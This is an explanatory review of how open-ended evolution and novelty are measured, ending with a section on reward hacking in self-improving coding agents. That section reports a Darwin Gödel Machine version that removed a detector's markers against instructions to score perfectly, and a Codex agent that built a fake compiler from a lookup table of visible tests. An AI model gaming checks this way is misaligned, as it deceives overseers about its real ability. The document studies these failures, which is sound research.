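In Avida, programs compete for space by copying themselves over one another. The "empty" environment rewards only efficient copying, while "logic-9" gives extra processor time to programs that compute simple logic functions. Dolson and colleagues ran each environment 30 times at populations of 500, 1,000 and 2,000. In the empty environment they also varied the filter length from 500 to 4,000 generations.

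The numbers in the table are effect sizes (Glass's Δ), meaning the difference from the baseline in units of the baseline's standard deviation. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| Measure | NK landscapes at the end of the run | Avida |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Near zero at baseline; higher with fast mutation (0.80), fitness sharing (0.63) and a small population (0.33) | Around 1 in the empty environment with a long enough filter; somewhat higher in logic-9 |
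| Novelty | Almost none at baseline; higher only with fast mutation (0.3) | Declined slowly, almost exactly in step with change |
| Complexity | Usually reached the maximum that the genome allowed; lower with fast mutation (−2.6) and a small population (−0.23) | Rose, fell and levelled off in the empty environment; kept rising in logic-9 |
| Ecology | Above baseline only with fitness sharing (0.91) | Low in every condition |

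Measuring change and novelty separately showed that fitness sharing raised change but not novelty, presumably because the population kept returning to genomes it had already found. The switching fitness function produced a brief burst of change after each switch. Complexity in the empty Avida environment fell because selection favoured shorter ways of copying.

Fast mutation raised novelty but sharply reduced complexity. Dolson and colleagues attribute the extra novelty to drift, which kept new lineages alive for longer than t. The only treatment with high novelty at the end therefore scored well partly because useless variants had passed the filter. A neutral shadow is designed to subtract this kind of persistence. Dolson and colleagues see some value in leaving drift in the measurement, since it can contribute to evolution, but suggest that using both methods may be worthwhile.

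The tests are good evidence that the measures respond sensibly, especially that they detect stagnation. They are weaker evidence that the measures would detect open-endedness, because neither system is an accepted example of it. Only one treatment created several niches, so the ecology measure had a single positive case.

A later paper, *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria, 2024), also supports keeping the measures apart. It followed one population of digital cells through ten distinct body forms and found that novelty, complexity and adaptation were only loosely related and sometimes moved in different directions. Moreno and colleagues chose this population from 40 because of its unusual shape, so the study shows that the three can diverge but not how often they do.

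### What the numbers depend on

**Filter length.** The Avida results show how much the choice of t can matter. Logic-9 has a single niche, so with a long enough filter, at most one new genome should take over in each interval and change should never exceed 1. Measured change was higher because t was too short to guarantee that only one lineage remained. Dolson and colleagues welcome this as a sign that more was happening in logic-9 than in the empty environment, but it also means that part of the difference between two systems can depend on the filter. They recommend using the same t relative to population size in every comparison, and setting t equal to the population size worked adequately in Avida. This convention is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the problem when selection is stronger in one system than in the other.

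**Finite runs.** The measures can't establish from a finite run that growth is unbounded. Dolson and colleagues say it isn't useful to classify change as bounded or unbounded. For diversity and complexity, they propose fitting several mathematical models to the data and checking whether the best-fitting one has a ceiling. Researchers have used this method on a long-running experiment with *E. coli*, where a power law without a ceiling best describes the growth in fitness. Fitting models is better than judging a graph by eye, but over a short run, a slow power law and a curve with a distant ceiling can look almost the same.

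Errors in the fitness test cause errors in the complexity count, because a site counts as meaningful only if removing it changes fitness. Moreno and colleagues first looked for unimportant instructions by disabling them one at a time and comparing the altered and original organisms side by side for 2,048 time steps. In 21 cases, edits that had seemed neutral in this test reduced fitness when the two versions competed directly. They suspect the first test was too short or too small to show every effect.

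Even an accurate fitness test can misrepresent ability. In the NK landscapes, a genome on any fitness peak, high or low, had maximum complexity. For a self-modifying agent, the equivalent test would be to disable each tool or prompt and run the benchmark again. If the agent had a script that detected the tests and printed the expected answers, disabling it would lower the score, so the script would count as meaningful complexity. Scores also vary between runs, so a single run could easily miss the effect of a tool that adds one point.

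Dolson and colleagues computed all four MODES measures on NK landscapes as well as in Avida. The objection by López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing open-ended evolution through undecidability mechanisms in random Boolean networks*, that MODES suits only specific systems and that some of its measures make sense only in Avida is therefore too strong if taken literally. But the definitions do assume a genome whose elements jointly determine fitness, and other systems need substitutes. When Lisa Soros used an early version of the framework in Chromaria, a world of coloured creatures, she had to define species by colour pattern and complexity by the size of each creature's neural network. Numbers from Chromaria and Avida are therefore not directly comparable, even though the measures have the same names.

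López-Díaz and colleagues offer a measure called Ω that needs no genome. They apply it to random Boolean networks, sets of on-off switches that update according to each other's states. Ω is high when a network keeps entering different long-lasting cycles, and zero when it settles into one cycle or never repeats itself. Researchers don't need to identify meaningful sites to use Ω, but in its present form it requires a fixed list of switches. As they acknowledge, López-Díaz and colleagues therefore can't use it to capture events that change which variables are relevant.

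### Entities that nobody named in advance

Fixed lists cause the "emergence" problem in activity statistics. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* that statistical tests of open-endedness in general can count only the kinds of entity that researchers specify beforehand.

*On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) reviews a distinction by Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues that makes the objection more precise. Variation explores possibilities within an existing model of the system. Innovation changes the model but uses the same concepts. Emergence requires concepts that the model lacked. Suppose researchers count the tools in a self-modifying agent. A faster file editor is a variation, and a tool that combines searching and editing might be an innovation. If the agent starts running copies of itself that divide up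 the work, the important new entity is a team, which the tool count doesn't include.

Researchers have tried several ways around this:

- They define a very large space of possible entities and start the system in a small corner of it. According to Packard and colleagues, this allows open-ended behaviour for a while, until the system exhausts the space. In the NK tests, complexity stopped at 20 because the genome had only 20 sites.
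- They describe the system at a lower level. De Pinho and Sinapayen, who counted gene values in the Tree of Life Simulation, mention modelling physics and chemistry instead of genes or individuals. New organisms could then form without anyone having defined them, but researchers would still have to find the organisms among the particles.
- They let an algorithm find the kinds afterwards. In a study of patents, Bedau and colleagues used a learning algorithm that detected clusters of related technology as the data arrived, and then gathered statistics on those clusters. This can pick up unexpected groupings, although the algorithm's design still determines what counts as a cluster.

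Packard and colleagues suggest that MODES differs by estimating how much evolutionary "space" is still available to a system. That seems to overstate what MODES does, because all four of its measures use genomes that have already appeared and provide little information about what the system could still reach.

### Generic measures first, specific ones later

Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham take the objection further, arguing that an open-ended system will eventually move outside any model of its behaviour, and so outside any measure based on that model. They therefore want researchers to focus on the mechanisms that produce open-endedness instead of just trying to quantify it.

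Stepney and Hickinbotham still use measurements, but in stages. Their example is Stringmol, in which strings of instructions act as small programs and one string has to copy another (Stepney, 2025, *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*). Parasites exploit the copying, and an arms race follows. According to the *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024), the analysis began with a generic measure of non-neutral evolutionary activity. Stepney and Hickinbotham then designed measures for particular innovations in the arms race. They expect any study of open-endedness to need both stages, and Channon and colleagues agree that researchers need system-specific measures too.

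This is a practical answer to the problem of unnamed entities, because researchers can add a specific measure once they notice something new. Because they design that measure after seeing the result, it can describe the innovation well but is poor evidence that the system innovates reliably, unless they also apply it to fresh runs. Someone must also notice the innovation first, which is difficult if the generic measures don't respond to it.

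*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) explicitly rejects Stepney and Hickinbotham's position and calls quantifying open-endedness both possible and important. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since Stepney and Hickinbotham do use measures but doubt that any fixed set of them will remain adequate.

Open-endedness is supposed to mean producing interesting novelty, but Kenneth Stanley and Lisa Soros argued in 2016 that interestingness is subjective. If so, an objective count may leave out the most important part. Packard and colleagues describe a simple system by Arend Hintze that keeps generating new entities that are all different but statistically very similar. A plain novelty count would keep rising, although few people would call the system inventive.

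Soros nevertheless used the early MODES measures in Chromaria two years later to test three proposed conditions for open-ended evolution: that creatures must meet a minimum standard before reproducing, that new types create new ways of meeting it, and that creatures control their own interactions with the world. She removed the conditions in controlled runs and found strong evidence that change and novelty in Chromaria require all three. This experiment only needed a measure that could compare versions of one system. Comparing different systems is harder, and Soros and colleagues reported in 2024 that the field still had no agreed standard measure. They called for more work on both objective and subjective measures.

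## Novelty as judged by an observer

What counts as "interesting" is subjective. One way to handle this is to choose an observer, which may be a person, a statistical model or a pretrained neural network, and test whether a system's output keeps surprising it. MODES counts a genome as novel if it has never passed the filter before, whereas an observer-based measure counts it as novel only if the observer could not have predicted it or has seen nothing like it.

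### Novel and learnable

Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind formalised this idea in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. On their definition, a system is open-ended for an observer if the artifacts it produces are both novel and learnable. An artifact can be an image, a paper or a new version of an agent. The two conditions are:

- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
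- Learnability: for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The observer uses the first t artifacts (or the first t′, a longer history) to predict a later artifact, T or T′. The loss ℓ(t, T) is the error of that prediction, and E is the expected value over any randomness in the artifacts. Novelty means that however much the observer has seen, there will always be a later artifact that is harder to predict. Learnability means that a longer history always gives a better prediction.

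These invented errors fit both conditions:

| Artifacts seen | Error on artifact 4 | Error on artifact 5 | Error on artifact 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Errors rise along each row because later artifacts are harder to predict, and they fall down each column because experience helps.

Although the definition does not mention interestingness, Hughes and colleagues account for it through the observer's choice of loss, which determines which features are worth predicting. For example, a research student reading another laboratory's papers ignores the font and pays attention to a new method, so only the method should count towards the prediction error.

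Standard measures of information have no such observer. *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026) points out that Shannon entropy rates pure noise as maximally informative, and that Kolmogorov complexity assumes an observer with unlimited powers of analysis. The paper instead measures learnability by how much a particular model's loss falls as it learns from an output.

### Noise, repetition and mathematics

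A television showing random noise does not count as novel because every frame comes from the same distribution, so frame 1,000 is on average no harder to predict than frame 100. Hughes and colleagues also consider a television that keeps switching to arbitrary new kinds of noise. Each switch may surprise the observer, but seeing the earlier kinds doesn't help to predict the next one, so this television isn't learnable.

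Suppose a system prints 2, 4, 8 over and over. Once the observer knows the cycle, its prediction error is zero for every future number. Later numbers are no harder to predict than earlier ones, and more experience can't reduce the error further, so both conditions fail.

**A growing body of mathematics** comes closest to passing. Someone who knows only arithmetic would struggle to predict calculus and would find modern topology even stranger, yet each subject makes some later ones easier to anticipate. But learnability requires every additional artifact to reduce the expected error on every later one. A new theorem about knots may not help anyone predict the next result about prime numbers, so real mathematics would probably fail. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is strict and suggest a weaker one, P(ℓ(t′, T) ≥ ℓ(t, T)) < δ, which only requires that extra experience rarely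 fails to improve a prediction.

Whether a system seems open-ended also depends on the observer's memory. A person reading ever harder Wikipedia articles may find them open-ended for a while. Eventually the reader forgets what a derivative is and finds the article on the chain rule harder to follow, despite having read more.

### Whose surprise counts

The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with programs that learn Go by playing against themselves. Expert players find the successive versions surprising and can learn from them. An oracle that already knew the optimal strategy would never be surprised. An average player would be surprised early on but would eventually be unable to learn from the program's unusual style.

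Whether an observer judges a system open-ended also depends on how long they watch. AdA, an agent that trains on tasks from a space of 25 billion variants, kept gaining new abilities for about a month before novelty began to plateau. Hughes and colleagues therefore call it finitely open-ended.

They have two replies to the worry that relying on an observer rules out objective claims. The first is that researchers can measure open-endedness once they fix an observer, for example by testing how well people predict a system's next output. This is convincing for comparisons that use the same observer, but it doesn't settle which observer to use. The second is that all reasonable observers might eventually agree if their predictions come to approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every computable explanation of the data. This is less useful in practice, because no computer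 can carry out the method exactly and agreement may take far longer than any real run.

Hughes and colleagues also require the loss to be fixed in advance, without knowledge of the system, because otherwise an observer could discard the system's output and invent its own material to be surprised by. Their definition allows a system to be its own observer, but this case is harder when the system can also rewrite that observer.

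Other papers have adopted the definition. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) uses it while noting its subjectivity, and *ROTATE* (2025), on training agents to work with unfamiliar teammates, describes how its system satisfies the two conditions. Measuring these conditions directly would require training a predictor on histories of different lengths and comparing its errors on the same future artifacts.

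### ASAL: a pretrained model as the observer

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, took a simpler route. Their method, ASAL, replaces the learning observer with a frozen one. The observer is CLIP, a neural network that turns images and captions into vectors, called embeddings, so that an image lies close to captions that describe it. ASAL gives a simulation this score:

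score(θ) = E_T [ max over T′ < T of ⟨f(x_T), f(x_T′)⟩ ]

Here θ stands for the simulation's settings, x_T is the frame after T steps, and f(x_T) is its embedding. The inner product ⟨ , ⟩ is high when two embeddings are similar. The formula takes each frame's similarity to the most similar earlier frame and averages these values over the run. A lower score means more novelty, so the search looks for the θ that minimises the score.

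Suppose the second frame of a run has a similarity of 0.9 to the first, so its value is 0.9. The third has similarities of 0.6 and 0.8 to the two before it, and its value is the higher of these, 0.8. If the fourth is an exact copy of the first, its value is 1 and the score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 1) / 3 = 0.9. If its closest match were only 0.4, the score would be 0.7. A simulation that keeps repeating itself therefore scores close to 1, the worst possible score.

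The embedding determines which differences count. If a creature moves from one corner to another, thousands of pixels change, but an embedding that mainly encodes the kind of object will hardly change. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that the representation "embodies the observer". They use CLIP as a stand-in for human perception.

However, the score leaves out learnability, which is half of the definition by Hughes and colleagues. CLIP doesn't learn during the run, and the score doesn't measure whether earlier frames help to predict later ones, so a slide show of unrelated photographs would score well.

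Kumar and colleagues scored all 262,144 "life-like" cellular automata, grid worlds in which a cell's next state depends on its current state and on how many of its neighbours are alive. Conway's Game of Life, famous for its complex patterns, ranked in the top 5%. This is reassuring, but the check is coarse because the top 5% contains about 13,000 rules. They also found that a rule chosen with CLIP moved through more varied regions of CLIP's embedding space than a rule chosen by comparing pixels. That result is nearly circular, because the search had optimised novelty in that space.

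Better evidence for using a pretrained model comes from a related task, in which ASAL collected diverse simulations instead of open-ended ones. Collections based on CLIP or on DINOv2, a model trained only on images, looked much more varied than those based on pixels, though this was judged by eye. CLIP seemed only slightly better than DINOv2, and Kumar and colleagues conclude that the choice of model doesn't seem to matter much.

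A later experiment suggests that the choice of model can matter when the model makes the selections itself. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by selecting the ones they liked, with vision-language models in place of the people. One of its measures, semantic recall, is based on the best-matching image in the archive for each noun on a list. Gemini 2.5 Pro did significantly better on this measure than every other model tried, including the newer Gemini 3 Pro preview. Switching to a newer judge can therefore change the result, and not necessarily for the better.

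A frozen observer also saturates. If all embeddings have the same length and a fixed number of dimensions, only finitely many can lie at least a given distance apart. In an endless run, clearly new frames must then become rarer, and the score must move towards its worst value whatever the simulation produces. Saturation doesn't affect rankings of short runs of equal length, but it means ASAL can't show that novelty continues without limit.

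### Novelty without usefulness

An observer who keeps learning avoids this limit, but the behaviour that surprises them can still be worthless. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent may keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without acquiring any information that improves its performance. For example, an agent might invent ever more elaborate rules for a game nobody plays.

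Their alternative counts only the information needed to earn reward. They study bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on unknown facts θ. The "bit-equivalent" of a reward level ρ is

B_ρ = the minimum of I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing an action A with expected reward of at least ρ,

where I(θ; A) is the mutual information, meaning how much the choice of action reflects about θ. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose average bit-equivalent grows at least in proportion to time.

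In one environment, an agent chooses among eight levers, each of which gives a fixed reward between 0 and 1. One pull reveals a number with infinitely many digits, which is technically an infinite amount of information. But the agent needs at most 3 bits to specify which lever to pull, so the bit-equivalent can never exceed 3 and the environment isn't open-ended. In another environment, the agent has an endless row of switches, most of which reduce the reward when on. It can always do better by finding another of the rare good ones. Zhu and Van Roy prove that this second environment is open-ended, and that a version with a capped reward is too.

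This definition handles usefulness better, but it needs a reward that researchers already trust, and for a self-modifying agent that reward is the score under dispute. The theory also covers only bandit problems so far. Hughes and colleagues anticipate part of the objection. They concede that a system exploring all of mathematics may produce only obscure theorems, and they treat steering such systems towards useful results as an open problem. In their framework, usefulness has to enter through the observer's loss, so someone still has to choose a loss that reflects it.

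### ANNECS: new challenges that agents later solve

Some researchers instead tie novelty to problems that agents can eventually solve. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, propose counting the "accumulated number of novel environments created and solved", or ANNECS. Their system generates obstacle courses together with two-legged agents that learn to cross them. A course adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

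1. When the system creates it, the course is neither too easy nor too hard, judged against every agent the run has produced so far.
2. Some agent in the run eventually solves it.

If existing agents can already handle every new course, the system has produced no meaningful challenge, and an impossible course does not count. These conditions loosely correspond to novelty and learnability, with a growing population of agents in place of the observer.

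The algorithm also compares how the agents rank on each course, although the count doesn't use this comparison. An agent that walks with one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground and comes last there, but may come first on a course full of stumps. A course that produces a new ranking probably poses a new kind of problem. Researchers can use this comparison in other domains because it requires no description of the terrain.

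The count for the original POET levelled off after about 20,000 iterations because its courses combined only a few types of obstacle. Enhanced POET uses small neural networks to draw the terrain, and its count rose almost linearly until the run ended at 60,000 iterations, slowing slightly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses that take longer to solve. They still expect the count to flatten eventually, because a simple obstacle world must run out of courses that a walker can physically cross.

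The researchers also respond to the objection that such a system is little more than a random walk through possible problems. They took 15 courses from the early, middle and late stages of five runs, and gave two standard learning algorithms the same computing budget that POET had spent on each course. Both did significantly worse than POET on the middle and late courses, whether they trained directly on the target course or started on flat ground and faced gradually harder versions of it. This is good evidence that the accumulated solutions help agents to learn hard skills. It doesn't show that every unit of ANNECS is worth the same, because a slightly rougher hill counts as much as an entirely new type of obstacle if it meets the two conditions.

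### OMNI: a language model as judge of interest

Many tasks are learnable but pointless, such as arranging the same cutlery in one more pattern. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to filter out such tasks, on the grounds that these models have learned from human writing what people find interesting.

OMNI first gives each task a weight according to learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate. It then gives the language model the tasks the agent does well, and the model predicts which others are interesting. OMNI multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001, so a weight of 0.5 drops to 0.0005 and the agent almost never practises that task.

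In Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, Zhang and colleagues mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones (such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of one) and 1,023 impossible ones. They also used BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, and AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen where the language model generates the tasks. The table gives the median number of tasks agents learned over ten runs.

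| Test | Random choice of tasks | Learning progress only | Learning progress and language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks (105) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI, 1,364 tasks | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR, unlimited tasks | 0 | 2 | 13 |

The second row is the most persuasive because agents learned more tasks overall even though the judge steered them away from 90 of the 105. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on agreeing with the judge about what is interesting. The evidence that the judge can identify interesting tasks is weaker. The judge performed almost as well as an oracle, but the experimenters had decided which tasks were boring, and numerical repeats are easy to recognise. The kitchen result is harder to interpret because the other two methods drew tasks at random, which were often too difficult, whereas the language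 model was used to select learnable ones.

A follow-up, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), adds a second check for settings with an unlimited supply of tasks. After a model writes a new task, a model given a separate prompt compares it with the most similar tasks in the archive and judges whether it is interestingly different. This catches near-copies but still relies on a model's judgment.

Agents optimized against any such judge can learn to score well without producing anything interesting. Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier formulas for novelty failed this way, with agents producing many superficially different but trivial solutions. They expect the same problem with their own judge. If developers trained a task generator to produce tasks that the judge rates as interesting, those ratings might stop indicating interest. They propose to keep retraining the judge on human ratings of its output. That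 should correct some of its errors, but only those that people notice, and scores from before and after an update are no longer directly comparable. In the experiments above, the judge only filtered or proposed tasks, and no one trained a generator against it, so the good results don't show how well it would work if someone did.

### Multi-Scale Path Divergence: a formula without a judge

Another response is to do without a learned judge. Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, searched for diverse simulations with explicit quantities such as evolutionary activity and how well the simulation compresses. Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin (2026), in *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence*, go further and propose a single formula, MSPD. It takes three steps:

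1. Divide the run into time windows. In each window k, record how every part of the system moves or changes. For a particle, this is the distribution L_i of its displacements.
2. Compute the heterogeneity h_k, the average distance between the distributions of two randomly chosen parts. If a share p of the parts follows one distribution and the rest follow another, h_k = 2p(1 − p) × D, where D is the distance between the two distributions. In practice, a correction removes differences due to small samples.
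3. Average the series h₁, h₂, … over longer and longer blocks, and measure how much the series changes from one block length to the next.

Written out, the last step is

MSPD = Σ_j w_j × ‖C_j h − U C_(j+1) h‖² / (‖C_j h‖² + η²), divided by Σ_j w_j.

C_j averages the series at block length j, U stretches the coarser series back to the same number of entries, w_j is a weight, and η is a small constant that stops near-zero series from getting large scores.

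With four windows, equal weights and a negligible η, MSPD is 0 if heterogeneity is constant at 2, 2, 2, 2, because averaging changes nothing. If heterogeneity is 0, 0, 0, 4, averaging in pairs gives 0, 2, which stretches to 0, 0, 2, 2. The squared difference from the original is 8, and dividing by the original's sum of squares gives 8 / 16 = 0.5. Averaging 0 and 2 gives 1, and the corresponding ratio is 2 / 4 = 0.5. MSPD is therefore 0.5.

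The formula worked as intended on artificial examples. Motionless particles scored 0, random motion scored close to 0, and a blob that split into separately moving groups scored highest. Two groups that moved differently but never changed had high heterogeneity and a low MSPD.

But the formula doesn't measure novelty. A series that alternates 0, 4, 0, 4 gets an MSPD of 0.25 although it only repeats, so a repeating pattern can pass this test even though it fails the definition by Hughes and colleagues. Akhtyrchenko and colleagues describe MSPD as measuring one aspect of dynamical complexity. The explicit formula also doesn't remove human choice, since researchers still select the parts, the distance and the length of the windows.

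The experiments mainly show that a search can raise the score. Optimised settings scored higher than matched random ones in nine of ten groups in Flow-Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life, and in all seven groups in a particle simulation. In Flow-Lenia, states with higher heterogeneity also led to more divergent futures in all ten runs. However, Akhtyrchenko and colleagues measured that divergence by using a pretrained image encoder to compare rendered frames, following ASAL, so the validation still depends partly on a learned observer.

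They had also planned to test whether MSPD yields results as rich as those of neural-network judges, but found no workable way to measure this. They haven't compared MSPD with ASAL on a shared task, and preliminary runs that correlated MSPD with a neural-network score were inconclusive.

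## Hidden tests and the gap between score and ability

A system can keep producing novelty without getting better at its tasks. To check whether a coding agent has become more able, researchers usually let it work against tests it can see, then score the result on hidden tests. If the visible score rises but the hidden score doesn't, the gain probably came from something other than greater ability.

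### Hackable and unhackable proxies

The visible score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the ability that developers want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when improving a proxy could make the true result worse. Let J₁(π) be the expected proxy reward of a policy π (a way of behaving) and J₂(π) its expected true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

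J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. To raise its proxy score, the robot must clean at least one more rewarded room, and the only unrewarded room it can skip in exchange is the kitchen, so the total value to the owner can't fall. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning just the attic raises the proxy score from 0 to 1 but lowers the value to the owner from 2 to 1.

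Even the better proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten. Their proxy rewards are 1 and 0.9, but their true rewards are 1 and 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the policy set includes all randomised policies and neither reward is constant, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does.

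For a finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently, they prove that some less trivial unhackable proxy always exists. An agent archive is also finite, but the next edit adds a version nobody has examined, and a proxy that ranked all the earlier versions acceptably may rank the new one wrongly.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts disagreements between the proxy and the true reward over behaviour that an optimiser might never reach, and a hackable proxy doesn't always lead to gaming. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also find it too restrictive and propose a different definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates as a formula. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy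 that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. If the initial agent is the reference, only an agent that ended up worse than it began would count as hacking. That is too lenient for measuring progress, because an agent could double its visible score with no gain in ability and not be counted. Here, metric gaming means raising the measured score without gaining the ability it is meant to show.

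### The proxy gap

Hackability describes what could go wrong. The proxy gap measures how far the two scores came apart in a particular run:

proxy gap = (V₁ − V₀) − (H₁ − H₀),

where V is the visible score, H is the hidden score, and 0 and 1 mark the start and end of the run. Suppose an agent goes from 40% to 70% on the visible tests and from 35% to 47% on the hidden ones. The gains are 30 and 12 points, so the proxy gap is 18 points. Subtracting the final scores would give 23 points, but 5 of those existed at the start because the hidden tests were harder. For the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot, the gains of 24 and 16.5 points give a gap of 7.5.

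A positive gap doesn't show whether gaming, accidental overfitting or luck produced it. A gap of zero doesn't prove real progress either, since the same shortcut may raise scores on both sets of tests.

### A perfect score from a disabled detector

The Darwin Gödel Machine's faked test logs came from a fault in the underlying model. When its context grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a tool call and an invented result as plain text, without running the tool. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the system for 150 iterations to try to remove this fault. The harness inserted markers whenever a tool really ran, and a detector searched the model's own text for those markers, which would indicate an imitated tool call. Each version could score up to 2 points, one for logs without invented tool use and one for real tool use in every call to the model.

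One version scored 1.67 by partly fixing the fault. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it did so by removing the markers the detector relied on, against explicit instructions, and left the fault in place. The two versions are a hackable pair in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, because the one with the higher score was worse at what the score was supposed to measure.

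According to Sakana AI, the developers caught this because the archive keeps a traceable record of every change to the code. They had no hidden score to compare with the visible one, so someone had to read the edit. Reading worked for a short edit, but it is impractical when agents write more code than people can review.

The agent couldn't see the detector's code during self-modification. Zhang and colleagues found that gaming was more frequent when the agent could see the code. Hiding it therefore helped, but wasn't enough, because the agent could still change the logs that the detector read.

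### Visible gains that disappear in real use

Four researchers at Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, have measured the difference between visible and hidden results in two studies. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reprints the first, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, alongside its larger successor.

The first study used two kinds of task. On 43 tasks from KernelBench, agents rewrote GPU kernels, the small programs that run a model's computations on a graphics processor. They saw how fast a kernel ran in isolation, while the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. On ten problems from ALE-Bench, agents designed algorithms for tasks such as scheduling and packing. They saw scores on a few test cases, while the hidden score covered the full set. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each worked for 100 steps per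 task, with three trials in each configuration.

Across all configurations, 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench improved the visible score without improving the hidden one. More optimisation made the problem worse on KernelBench, where the share of tasks with a visible speedup exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 points at step 10 and 57.8 points at step 100.

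The KernelBench figure probably overstates gaming. If a kernel takes up 2% of a training step and becomes twice as fast, the whole step shortens by only 1%, which timing noise could hide. The study counts any measured training speedup of 1.0 or less as gaming, so it could mislabel such a real improvement. The figure's growth with the number of steps is more informative, since the same threshold applied throughout.

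The researchers also tried a remedy called retrospection. At certain points, the model reviewed the history of its own run for signs that it was exploiting the benchmark, and the harness added any warning to later prompts. The table shows the share of optimisations labelled as gaming, pooled over the three models.

| When the model reviewed its run | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
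| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Some of this pattern may be noise, since there is no obvious reason why reviewing 15% of steps would help when reviewing 10% or 20% does not. The last row is no more reassuring, because the trigger that worked best on KernelBench did worst on ALE-Bench. Retrospection did not change the visible score or how candidates were selected, so an agent that detected a problem still had the same target.

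### SpecBench: longer programs, larger gaps

In SpecBench, agents must build 30 complete programs, each from a written specification. The reference versions range from a 1,500-line JSON parser to a 110,000-line operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might separately check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a hidden test might require all three in one query. Each task has an average of 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones.

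Zhao and colleagues define the gap as the final visible pass rate minus the final hidden pass rate. This is close to the proxy gap above if the unfinished starter code passes almost no tests in either set. They tested Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax. They ran each agent with three search strategies, which differ in how they choose the next program to refine.

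Nearly all visible scores were close to the maximum, but hidden scores varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Length predicted the gap only loosely (R² = 0.21), but the largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none reached zero, and longer searches didn't reliably close them.

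The clearest case of gaming was a C "compiler" that didn't compile anything. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The fake compiler looked up the answer whenever it recognised a program, and scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones, but the search discarded it because it selected by visible score.

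Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the parts didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues include these failures in their measure of reward hacking, although they acknowledge that the failures aren't deliberate. An honest programmer of limited skill would produce the same kind of gap between visible and hidden scores, so the gap measures how much the visible score overstates ability rather than how often agents cheat.

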